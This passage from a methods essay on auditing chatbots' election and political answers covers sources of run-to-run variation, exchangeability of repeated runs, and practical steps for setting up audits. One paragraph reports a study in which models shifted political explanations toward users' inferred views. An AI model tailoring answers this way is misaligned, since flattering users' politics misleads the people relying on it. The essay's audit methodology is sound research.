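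The wording varied much more than the answers did. On one set of questions, about jokes made from the names of bands and films, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 95% of the questions, but did not write exactly the same text in all ten runs for any of them. (The study also contains a gap of 72 points, for the model Mixtral on college mathematics. That is a gap between two imaginary runs, one made up of Mixtral's best answer to each question and the other of its worst.)

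Longer answers were less stable, perhaps because each extra token is another chance to diverge. When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared. This fits the batching explanation, although they could not inspect the commercial services.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran coding prompts 50 times each on three Claude 4.5 models at temperature 0. Each combination of prompt and model produced between 3 and 21 different texts, but the differences were superficial and did not affect the score. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked models to rank candidate solutions to arithmetic problems and got different rankings from identical requests at all four providers they tested. The candidates were so nearly tied that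 the slightest change could reorder them, so the test was close to a worst case.

Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to give the same results at any batch size. It helped only while the server was quiet. Under heavy load, disagreement between repeated rankings rose 8.4-fold, to about the level of the commercial services, possibly because a busy server also changes how it divides long requests into pieces. Thinking Machines had noted that this has to stay fixed as well. The remedy seems less dependable than the Feynman experiment suggests. None of the technical information returned with the answers, such as the system fingerprint, predicted how stable a provider's rankings would be.

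### Does rounding matter at ordinary temperatures?

At temperature 0, rounding can change an answer only if two tokens are nearly tied for first place. At higher temperatures, it can change answers in more cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities directly on four fairly small models. Batching noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but had much less effect on those close to 0 or 1. The paper concludes that rounding will probably have a real effect on text at ordinary temperatures too.

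This is plausible for any single text, but matters much less for how often each answer appears. Suppose rounding makes the probability that Dana's answer begins with "Yes" 71% in half of all runs and 75% in the other half. The overall rate is still 73%. If the change is independent from run to run, the noise floor is the same as with a constant 73%. Rounding changes which runs produce a yes, but which runs did so was already random. Chauvin and colleagues likewise treat rounding as far less important than sampling whenever the temperature is well above 0.

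Rounding differences could matter more if runs made close together share them. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), accuracy at temperature 0 varied more between sessions than it would have if the thousands of answers had varied independently. The researchers attribute this to choices about batching or numerical precision that affected whole groups of answers at once. They inferred this from the spread of the scores and did not observe it directly. If they are right, 100 answers from one session contain less information than 100 independent ones.

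### What the rest of the service adds

An auditor can detect run-to-run variation by repeating a question on one account within an hour. Detecting differences between accounts requires several accounts, and detecting changes that affect everyone requires repeating the question on several dates.

Web search can vary in more than one of these ways. The model may search in one run but not in another, or use a different query, and the search results are noisy. These differences add to the noise floor. But if a newspaper publishes a new estimate of the rent measure's effects overnight, every run may change the next day, and only a comparison between days will show the change. Developers using an API usually have to turn search on, although *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* notes that Perplexity's Sonar searches by default.

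Routing is harder to classify. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that companies might send requests to lighter models at busy times, or choose a model by the type of question. Routing would then vary from run to run or during the day. A company could also route by subscription, and the difference would then be tied to the account.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a single model name can refer to more than one system. When Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 when its training data ended, it gave two different dates at different times on 28 September 2026. Models are unreliable about such facts, but on other days the later date coincided with longer comments on political reforms. An auditor can often request a dated version of a model through an API, as *Answering the persona, not the person* did for GPT-5-mini. This should prevent deliberate switching to another model, but not variation caused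 by rounding.

A hidden system prompt usually applies to all users for a period. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If an auditor had collected answers only during such an incident, even 1,000 agents would have shared the altered prompt, and their answers might have looked consistent. Auditors can avoid the company's chat prompt only by using the API.

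Chatbot companies, like search engines, often assign A/B tests by account. Suppose a company gives 10% of accounts a version that answers yes to Dana's question in 20% of runs, compared with 70% for the normal version. An auditor who asked 100 times from a single account would get about 70 yeses, or about 20 if the account happened to be in the test. The noise floor would be 0.42 or 0.32, and neither figure would look suspicious. If the auditor then compared that test account with a normal account on a rival service that behaves identically, the excess difference would be 0.25, all of it due to the chance assignment of one account. An auditor with 20 accounts would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one in the test group.

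A gradual rollout has much the same effect as an A/B test, which outsiders rarely learn about. Mistral started moving accounts to a new version of its chat service in phases on 14 September 2026, and Vasilyev's account switched on 27 September. Between those dates, two people could have asked Mistral's chatbot the same question and reached different systems. The new system also varied less, with the average difference between two same-day scores for a presidential action falling from 0.66 to 0.46 points, so a noise floor measured on one account before the switch would have been wrong for another account that had already moved.

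Memory is also tied to the account, and it can change political answers in particular. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then generated political explanations with and without each student's history, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views.

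The ratings differed about half the time. Some of that is presumably chance, since two explanations written without any history would also differ. More tellingly, explanations moved towards the student's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views. Fresh or unpersonalised accounts remove most of this influence, so it is one of the few sources of variation that an outsider can largely control.

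| Source | Level at which it acts | Can an outsider fix it? | Counterpart in a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Run | Only partly, through some APIs | No close one; random reordering of results is the nearest |
| Rounding | Run, perhaps shared by runs close together | Only by running an open model on a suitable server | Small differences between data centres |
| Web search | Run and period | Sometimes, by switching search off | Updates to the index, and the engine's other noise |
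| Routing | Run, account or period | Partly, by requesting a dated model through an API | Sending a search to a different data centre |
| System prompt | Usually period | Not in the chat interface | A change to the ranking rules |
| A/B tests and gradual rollouts | Usually account, for a period | No, but using many accounts can reveal them | A/B tests |
| Memory | Account | Mostly, with fresh or unpersonalised accounts | Personalisation from a user's history |

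## When repeated answers can be treated as exchangeable

An auditor who collects 100 answers to a question can count how many are wrong. Whether that count describes next week's answers, or the answers other people get, depends on what the 100 runs had in common. Statisticians analyse this with the concept of exchangeability. Sampling affects each run separately, but a new system prompt can affect every run for weeks, and an A/B test can affect every run from one account.

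### What exchangeability means

Record each run as 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and write X₁ for the first run's result, X₂ for the second's, and so on. The runs are exchangeable if shuffling the results never changes their probability:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n))

for every way σ of reordering the numbers from 1 to n. With three runs, for instance, "wrong, right, right" must be exactly as likely as "right, right, wrong".

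Runs are independent if the results of some give no information about the results of the others. Independent runs with the same error rate are always exchangeable, but exchangeable runs can be dependent.

Imagine a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote. On half of all days it does so in 20% of runs and on the other half in 40%, and the auditor can't tell which kind of day it is. The average error rate is 30%. Two runs on the same day then have these probabilities:

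| First run, second run | Probability | If the runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Wrong, right | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Right, wrong | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Right, right | 0.50 | 0.49 |

"Wrong, right" and "right, wrong" are equally likely, so the runs are exchangeable, but they are not independent. After one wrong answer, the chance that the next is also wrong is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, because the first mistake makes it more likely that the day's error rate is 40%.

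Repeated answers are not exchangeable when their order affects their joint probability. If the company changes the service at noon and the error rate rises from 20% to 40%, the probability of a right answer in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, while the probability of a wrong answer followed by a right one is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

Runs can also be exchangeable but add almost no information. Some services may store an answer and return it when someone repeats the question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists this practice, called response caching, as a threat to repeated testing. If a service returned the same stored answer for all of an auditor's 100 runs, the runs would be exchangeable because their order would make no difference, but they would contain no more information than a single run.

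### De Finetti's theorem

The registration example follows a general pattern, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti described in a theorem. If a sequence of yes/no results would stay exchangeable however long it continued, it behaves as if chance first picked a hidden rate θ, and each run then came out wrong with probability θ, independently of the others. For a particular sequence of n runs with k wrong answers,

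P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

where μ is the distribution of the hidden rate. In the example, μ gives a probability of one half to 0.2 and one half to 0.4.

The hidden rate can reflect anything the runs share, such as that day's system prompt, the model version, or the account's test group. The theorem cannot show which of these it reflects.

As an auditor adds runs on a single day, the share of wrong answers settles on that day's θ. If θ is 40% that day, the runs look exactly like independent runs from a service that is always wrong 40% of the time. The auditor can't learn from any number of these runs that the rate may be 20% the next day.

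(The theorem needs the sequence to be extendable without limit. If someone writes "wrong" on one card and "right" on another, shuffles them and turns over both, the two results are exchangeable, but no hidden rate could produce them, because the first card determines the second. An auditor can usually keep asking, so this rarely matters in practice.)

### Three levels, three kinds of conclusion

An auditor can ask whether single runs are interchangeable, whether windows are, and whether accounts are.

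| Level | What exchangeability means there | Conclusions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within a window | Any run is as typical as any other run in that window | How much answers vary at one time; whether two services differed at that time |
| Windows | Any day or hour is as typical as any other | How often a service is wrong over a whole campaign; whether a difference between services lasts |
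| Accounts | Any account is as typical as any other | What share of users get a wrong answer |

The first level is enough for an auditor to claim that two chatbots treated the audit's own accounts differently on Tuesday afternoon. Permutation tests of this claim rely on the fact that, if the chatbots did not differ, the auditor could also shuffle runs between them. The auditor needs all three levels to claim that one chatbot misinformed voters more often than the other during October.

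Runs collected within one time window may be exchangeable with each other but not with runs from another window, because the endpoint may have changed in between. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 likely changes. Most endpoints therefore probably stayed the same for months, but an auditor could not have known in advance which ones would.

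Accounts can also differ at a given moment. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. As a result, some people got many bad answers while others got none. About 30% of the people using the company's coding tool had at least one message misrouted.

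Gradual rollouts have a similar effect. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and opened it first to a limited set of organisations.

For developers, the service used to reach a model can also affect how much its answers vary. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) repeatedly sent the same 70 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's own API and through Amazon's cloud service. The requests asked whether documents met a requirement and which passages supported the answer. Across repeats within one day, the model cited different passages for 11 of the requests through Anthropic's API, but for only one through Amazon's service.

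### A hundred runs on one day

In the registration example, the error rate averages 30% and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.10. An auditor who asks 100 times on one day would normally calculate the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, as

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046.

That is about right for the error rate on that day. But if the auditor wants the long-run rate, the day itself is a random draw, and the formula leaves this out. With D days and m runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

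Var(θ)/D + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(D × m).

The first term comes from the choice of days, and only sampling more days can reduce it. The second comes from randomness within days, and more runs reduce it, whether they are on the same days or new ones. Here Var(θ) is 0.10² = 0.01, and E[θ(1 − θ)], the average variance of a single run within a day, is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

| Schedule | Total runs | Standard error for the long-run rate |
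|---|---|---|
| 100 runs on one day | 100 | 0.11 |
| 10 runs on each of 10 days | 100 | 0.055 |
| 1 run on each of 100 days | 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 runs on one day | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |

Spreading the same 100 runs over ten days halves the error, while a million runs on one day do barely better than a hundred. For the long-run rate, 100 runs on a single day are worth only about 17 independent ones. (This assumes that the days vary independently. If the rate drifts slowly, ten days in a row resemble one another and provide less information than ten scattered ones.)

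Comparing two services on the same day does not solve the problem, because it removes only the variation from causes they share, such as breaking news. Suppose both have a long-run error rate of 30%, their daily error rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an auditor asks each of them 100 times on the same afternoon. The usual test at the 5% level would report a difference about 40% of the time. That difference would usually be real on that day but disappear within days.

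A political audit that asks 20 questions 50 times each has 1,000 answers, but it still covers only 20 questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each with a given prompt. On 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation counted lasting differences between problems as run-to-run noise.

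### Do answers follow the clock?

The daily standard deviation of 0.10 is invented, and real services may be steadier. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, tried to measure how a model's average performance varies over time. They gave one physics problem, about batteries and light bulbs, to a dated version of GPT-4o through the API at temperature 1. They asked it ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025 and collected 6,930 answers. Each answer scored between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25, and the average was 0.632.

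Tschisgale and Wulff found no long-term trend. They averaged each group of ten answers and ran a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each wave accounts for. Six waves were stronger than they expected by chance, lasting 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these accounted for 20.3% of the variance, which they attribute to daily and weekly cycles.

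The study's own numbers give reason to doubt this. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068, even if the service never changed. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance of the averages, the total is about 0.0069, almost exactly what sampling alone would produce. If cycles had added a fifth of the variance on top of sampling noise, the total would have been about 0.0083.

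The six waves are not very surprising either. Fourier analysis splits even pure noise into waves. The researchers tested about 88 wavelengths, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, so about four should have passed even without any cycles. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about 28% of the time.

There was also no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that a daily rhythm whose shape changes over the week should instead produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The first matches a peak they found, but the second is nearly three hours from the closest one. They attribute the gap to the limited resolution of the analysis. Their explanation is hard to refute because it allows peaks at so many lengths.

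Small cycles may still exist, since the total variance is consistent with real changes in GPT-4o's average score with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03, but the study provides little evidence for them. It also used a single physics problem, chosen because the model got it right only some of the time, so readers can't infer from it how answers about rent control or voter registration vary.

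The proposed cause is server load, which does vary with the time of day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted models were lowest between about 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m. A company might respond to a busy period by shortening prompts or switching to a cheaper version of the model. But heavier load doesn't necessarily change the answers. When *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a data-analysis task with GPT-4.1 on five days, the model responded faster at the weekend, while average results stayed roughly the same. Anthropic says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

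### Does waiting a day make a difference?

Zhu and Zhang prepared 100 requests, each for a model to rank ten candidate solutions, and sent the full set five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds. For every pair of rounds, they calculated the share of requests that got exactly the same ranking both times. The median share was 0.805 for rounds on the same day and 0.800 for rounds on different days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference.

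A repeat of the experiment on five more days in August 2026 gave 0.815 and 0.810. Same-day agreement was 0.78 on one of those days and between 0.80 and 0.825 on the others. This suggests that the noise floor may vary from day to day, although with only five rounds a day the dip could be chance.

Four companies' services gave the same picture, tested on two days each.

| Service | Same-day agreement | Same-day minus cross-day agreement |
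|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.879 | 0.000 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| Qwen | 0.775 | −0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.740 | 0.000 |

The services differed from one another much more than any of them differed from day to day. An auditor who measured the noise floor on DeepSeek and applied it to Mistral would have underestimated Mistral's by about half.

Load did lower agreement on Zhu and Zhang's own server, from 98.7% to 89.3%, excluding malformed replies. Suzuki, using similar software, got identical outputs even with eight simultaneous senders, but no longer did after lowering the limit on how much text the server reads in one step. Runs made in the same busy hour may therefore share a higher level of random variation, even if the average answer stays the same.

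Suzuki also compared newer models' answers across days. Suzuki sent each of the 70 requests to seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, through two routes per model, five times on each of two days. Each answer was a label of "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine". Suzuki reports that labels differed no more between days than within a day for 13 of the 14 combinations of model and route.

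Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. On each day it gave the same label in all five runs of every request. But the next day the label changed for one request through one of Google's routes and for two through the other, under the same model name. An auditor who tested on only one day would have called those labels perfectly stable. If a request's label were an even toss-up between two options, the chance of getting one label five times on one day and the other five times the next would be only 1 in 512. The runs on each day evidently shared something that had changed by the next, much as de Finetti's theorem allows.

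### How the studies could fit together

Tschisgale and Wulff's results and Zhu and Zhang's could both be right, because exact agreement is a poor way to detect small shifts in an average. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had no substantial cycles and the six waves were mostly noise.

For a yes/no answer, two runs from different days conflict more often than two runs from the same day, by exactly 2 × Var(θ). With a daily standard deviation of 0.10, as in the registration example, same-day runs conflict 40% of the time and runs from different days 42%. Zhu and Zhang decided before starting to treat any gap below 0.03 as no real difference, so they would have disregarded this gap of 0.02. The margin of error for their five-day round extends to a gap of 0.03, which for a yes/no answer would correspond to a daily standard deviation of about 0.12.

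Tschisgale and Wulff report even smaller cycles. Taken at face value, these have a standard deviation of about 0.037, which would change agreement on a yes/no question by less than 0.003.

The schedules also limited which cycles the audits could detect. Comparing rounds on the same day with rounds on different days cannot reveal a 24-hour cycle, because it affects both alike. Two days of data cannot reveal a weekly cycle, and five cannot do so reliably.

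The two studies also measured different kinds of variation. Zhu and Zhang worked at temperature 0 with nearly tied candidates, while Tschisgale and Wulff worked at temperature 1, where ordinary sampling causes most of the variation. Neither study used a chat interface or asked about politics.

The evidence suggests that day-to-day shifts through an API are usually small compared with run-to-run variation, though there are exceptions such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor shouldn't assume that a chat interface is equally steady, because it has more parts that the company can change, including the system prompt and the search tool.

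### Search agents shared a hidden state too

The same limit applied to the search audits. In Urman and colleagues' audit, agents running simultaneously on the same engine were close to exchangeable. But in de Finetti's terms, they all depended on a single draw of the hidden state, which here included the engine's index, the news and the ranking rules at that moment.

A change in the hidden state is harder to notice in a chatbot than in a search engine. A search engine in a fixed state returns fairly similar pages, so an overnight change stands out even with a few agents. A chatbot in a fixed state may give a wrong deadline in 20% of runs, and an auditor needs many runs on each day to distinguish that rate from 40%.

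### Checks an auditor can run

Nobody can prove that runs are exchangeable, but exchangeability has consequences that an auditor can test.

If runs are exchangeable, every pair has the same expected difference, so two runs a minute apart should differ as much, on average, as two runs a week apart. An auditor can group the pairs by the time between them and compare their average differences. A larger difference between runs further apart in time suggests that something changed.

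This check can be weak for yes/no answers, as the 2-point gap in the registration example shows, and it is often easier to compare daily error rates directly. With 50 runs on each of 20 days and no day effect, the daily rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.065 from sampling alone. With the day effect from the example, the standard deviation would be about 0.12, and 20 days are enough to tell the two apart. With only ten runs on each of ten days, the figures would be 0.145 and 0.173, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

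Exchangeable runs should also show no trend with run order. The auditor can plot the results in the order they were collected, or compare the first half with the second. If the error rate doubled from 20% to 40% halfway through 100 runs, the halves would have around 10 and 20 wrong answers, a difference barely large enough to notice. Comparing halves can also miss a cycle, because its rises and falls can cancel out within each half.

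A check for drift across runs has to use the order in which the runs were actually processed. Zhou and colleagues compared runs by number and found no pattern, but they had submitted all five runs of each problem in one batch job, and the provider could process them in any order. They note that their check could not have detected drift during the hours the job took, and they recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the runs.

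Finally, runs from one account should be no more alike than runs from different accounts. In the earlier example of an A/B test, 10% of accounts got a version that answered yes in 20% of runs, and the rest got one that answered yes in 70%. Two runs from the same account would conflict 41% of the time on average, and two from different accounts 45.5%. To detect this difference, an auditor needs many accounts and at least two runs from each. With one run per account, there are no same-account pairs to compare, but the overall average is less affected by the problem because no single account has much weight.

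Cached answers can pass all three checks because identical copies show no trend and no clusters. A fault that affects every run equally, such as an altered system prompt, can also pass, and only runs from another date could reveal it.

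## Setting up the agents and the schedule

To run those checks, an auditor needs answers from several accounts and several dates, with the time of each answer recorded. The auditor can't go back and collect more answers from a past date, so they have to settle the interface, accounts, questions, timing and records before collecting anything.

### Step 1: Choose the chat interface or the API

A dispute over the US midterms of November 2026 shows that an audit's findings can depend heavily on whether the auditor uses the chat interface or the API.

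The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, on 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or factually wrong. On those questions, a third of Claude's answers and a tenth of ChatGPT's were wrong or outdated. According to McQue's article for NPR, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

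Anthropic's objection is plausible, because companies add some election safeguards outside the model. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would display voting information from its partner Democracy Works when people asked about registration or polling places. A program that sends the same question through the API would presumably get only the model's own text. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* notes that Anthropic itself ran some election tests on its models before applying system prompts and monitoring.

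The nonprofit's reply would answer the objection if the web check was large enough. Suppose the testers collected 30 answers on the web and found errors in ten. The true error rate there could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%, so "comparable" could describe a chat interface that was much safer or much worse.

The testers seem to have repeated their questions from day to day. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counts 151,872 answers from 85 days between 24 July and 20 October. That is about four answers per service, race and day, for questions on at least six subjects, from candidates' backgrounds to voting rules. This left little room to ask the same question twice in a day, and the nonprofit mentions no same-day repeats in either post. Without same-day repeats, it is hard to tell whether Claude's one-third error rate came from consistently failing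 the same questions or from answering every question wrong a third of the time.

An auditor can avoid this argument by sending a few of the questions through both routes at the same time. Running five questions 20 times each would give 100 answers per route, and the excess difference between the routes would show whether the API can stand in for the chat interface on those questions. The result applies only to that service and period.

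If the audit is about what voters read, the main collection should use the chat interface, because API answers may differ from the ones voters see. The API can be used for pilot tests and larger supplementary samples. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) cites evidence that search engine APIs sometimes return different results from the ordinary search pages. Collecting data through the chat interface can be difficult, however. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, wanted larger samples than such studies usually have when it studied chatbots before the 2024 state elections. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on every chatbot except Copilot.

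Some of those barriers are legal. Companies' consumer terms have commonly forbidden using scripts to operate the chat page or collect its answers, whereas companies offer the API for programs to use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main US computer-crime law. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow that decision, and a company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to some data from very large platforms and search engines, but it applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as one of these. An auditor should read the terms in force on the first day, save a copy, and get legal advice before automating a chat page.

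Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company collected aggregate usage data for three outside research groups. Such data can help an auditor choose realistic questions, but access to it does not give the auditor permission to run fake users.

### Step 2: Set up the accounts

An auditor who uses the chat interface can ask without logging in, open temporary chats, or create new accounts for the audit.

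| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Logged out | No account history; nothing to register | Some services or features may require an account; the service can still use cookies and location |
| Temporary chat | Quick; works on an account the auditor already has | May still draw on memories and custom instructions unless the auditor switches them off |
| New account | No history at the start; the auditor can compare accounts and follow each one over time | Slow to set up; the account builds up a history unless memory is off |

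New accounts with memory off are usually best for a repeated audit, because the auditor can compare the accounts to look for A/B tests. Logged-out runs suit an audit of the answers casual users see, but the auditor may not be able to tell whether the service treats two runs as coming from the same visitor.

All the accounts should be on the same kind of plan. An auditor who wants to study the effect of account history should vary it within one service. States United, a US nonprofit, reports in *AI and Elections* that it collected 402 answers in early 2026 under three conditions: a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI on an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Comparing the two Google conditions can reveal an effect of history or login, but comparing ChatGPT with either of them can't separate the effect of the account from that of the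 service.

Location matters more for voting than for most subjects. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that election procedures differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Agents in different places may therefore get correct answers that conflict. The auditor can put all the agents in one place and name the state in the question. It is also worth checking where outside databases place each agent's IP address, because Hannak and colleagues' rented machines in Virginia received British links.

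The language setting should also be the same in the browser, the account and the prompt, because an account left in Spanish by mistake would raise the noise floor. In the test for Innovating for the Public Good, voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English, according to Gardner. An auditor who wants to study that gap should treat Spanish as a separate condition with its own repeated runs.

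### Step 3: Write the questions

People who ask Claude about elections mostly want information. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly one election conversation in 50, were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. A set of 20 questions could therefore be mainly about voting rules and candidates' positions, with a few requests for advice on lesser-known contests.

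Innovating for the Public Good took its prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This keeps the auditor's own phrasing out of the questions, but people probably type longer and more personal questions into a chatbot than into a search box. An auditor can also ask a group of voters to write the prompts. In either case, the auditor should settle the wording before seeing any answers.

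An auditor then has to keep repeats, which use exactly the same words and punctuation to measure run-to-run variance, separate from paraphrases, which ask for the same thing in other words to measure how sensitive a service is to wording. Suppose that three ways of asking Dana's question about rents get a yes in 50%, 70% and 90% of runs. On average, two runs would conflict 37% of the time with the same wording and 45% with different wordings. If the auditor asked each question once in each wording and called the result a noise floor, it would be 8 percentage points too high.

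Paraphrases are still useful, because Dana and Luis are unlikely to choose the same words. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The models were fairly consistent across paraphrases, but less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Political audits mostly cover controversial topics. Those models are old, so an auditor should measure sensitivity to wording again in the models being audited.

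To measure both, the auditor can write, say, three wordings of each question and repeat each wording the same number of times on every service. This triples the number of answers. To collect fewer, the auditor can use several wordings for only a few of the questions.

Some changes in wording also change what the user seems to want. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with innocent, leading and malicious prompts, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the last two as reflecting real use. An average over all three describes how a chatbot handles that mix of users. Describing the spread between the three prompt types as chance would be misleading, because the testers created it on purpose.

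Each question should go into a fresh conversation. In a continuing conversation the model sees its earlier answers, and a question about immigration could colour the answer to one about rents. (An auditor who wants to study this effect has to vary the order on purpose and treat whole conversations as the units.)

Fresh conversations do not remove every effect of question order. A company may switch users of a free plan to a smaller model after a certain number of messages. If every agent asked about registration deadlines last, that question alone might get the smaller model's answers. The auditor should therefore put the questions in a new random order each day.

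### Step 4: Fix the timing

Agents on all the services should ask the same question at the same time. Ulloa and colleagues, who also wrote *The Matter of Chance*, built software that does this for search engines and used it in 15 rounds of data collection between February 2020 and May 2021, with 20 to 720 agents. Each agent was a browser with two extensions. One typed, clicked and scrolled, and the other sent every page to a central server. As in the team's audit of February 2020, the agents started a new search every seven minutes and cleared their browsers in between. A check after 6.25 minutes made sure that any agent running late was ready for the next start.

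A chatbot audit can run all its agents on the same schedule. If the agents all ask the questions in the same order, reshuffled each day, the answers compared between services are collected within a few minutes of each other, and no question is always last.

Ulloa and colleagues prefer one machine per search engine, all started together. With too few machines for this, one agent has to take the services in turn, and a simple rotation can distort the comparison. They give the example of an agent that moves to the next engine and the next query after every search. With two engines and four queries, it sends the first and third queries only to one engine and the second and fourth only to the other, so any difference in results could come from the queries rather than the engines. An auditor with only one machine should put each question to all the services before moving to the next question, and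 shuffle the order of the services each time.

A window should be as short as the collection allows, and the auditor should repeat it at different hours and on different days. It is better to space the days out, because consecutive days tend to have the same news and the same version of each service.

During a campaign, the correct answer to a question may differ between the first window and the last because registration deadlines pass, candidates withdraw and courts change the rules. For each question, the auditor should record the correct answer on each day, with a link to the official source.

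### Step 5: Save everything the user would see

Disk space is cheap, and an answer that the auditor failed to save is gone for good. The record of each run should have at least these fields:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, with a number for the question and for the wording | Separates repeats from paraphrases |
| Start and end times, with the time zone | Needed for comparing runs in order, by hour and by day |
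| Account, plan, browser, machine and internet address | Reveals clusters of answers by account or location |
| Model name shown on the page and the settings chosen | Catches changes that the company displays |
| Full text of the answer and a screenshot | Notices and information boxes may be missing from the text alone |
| Searches shown, cited links and copies of the linked pages | Shows whether answers differ because their sources do |
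| Outcome: complete answer, partial answer, refusal, error or no reply | Prevents failures from disappearing |

The auditor should copy the cited pages on the day the chatbot cites them. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that researchers at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, found that some of the links chatbots gave them were broken, many of them to government sources. Without copies, anyone who found a broken link a month later could not tell whether the chatbot had invented the page or the government had removed it.

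Auditors can also use saved answers to settle questions that nobody had thought of at the start. On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. Innovating for the Public Good searched its stored answers and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll, on 83 of its 85 days of collection. The saved links showed how the polls had got in. The answers did not cite Wedgewood's own website, but 481 cited the polling tables at 270toWin. Copilot gave 298 of these answers and Gemini gave 13. More repeats would not have exposed this error, because many runs relied on the same tables. An auditor who saw several chatbots quote the same figure day after day might have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

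Some services show what the model searched for as well as what it cited. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five AI models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. With such records, an auditor can tell whether two runs that disagree read different pages or drew different conclusions from the same ones.

### When agents fail or chatbots refuse

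Some runs will fail, and the failures are rarely random. Ulloa and colleagues measure failures using coverage, the share of assigned agents that collected at least one page of results. Coverage was above 80% in most conditions and often nearly complete, but some gaps were large.

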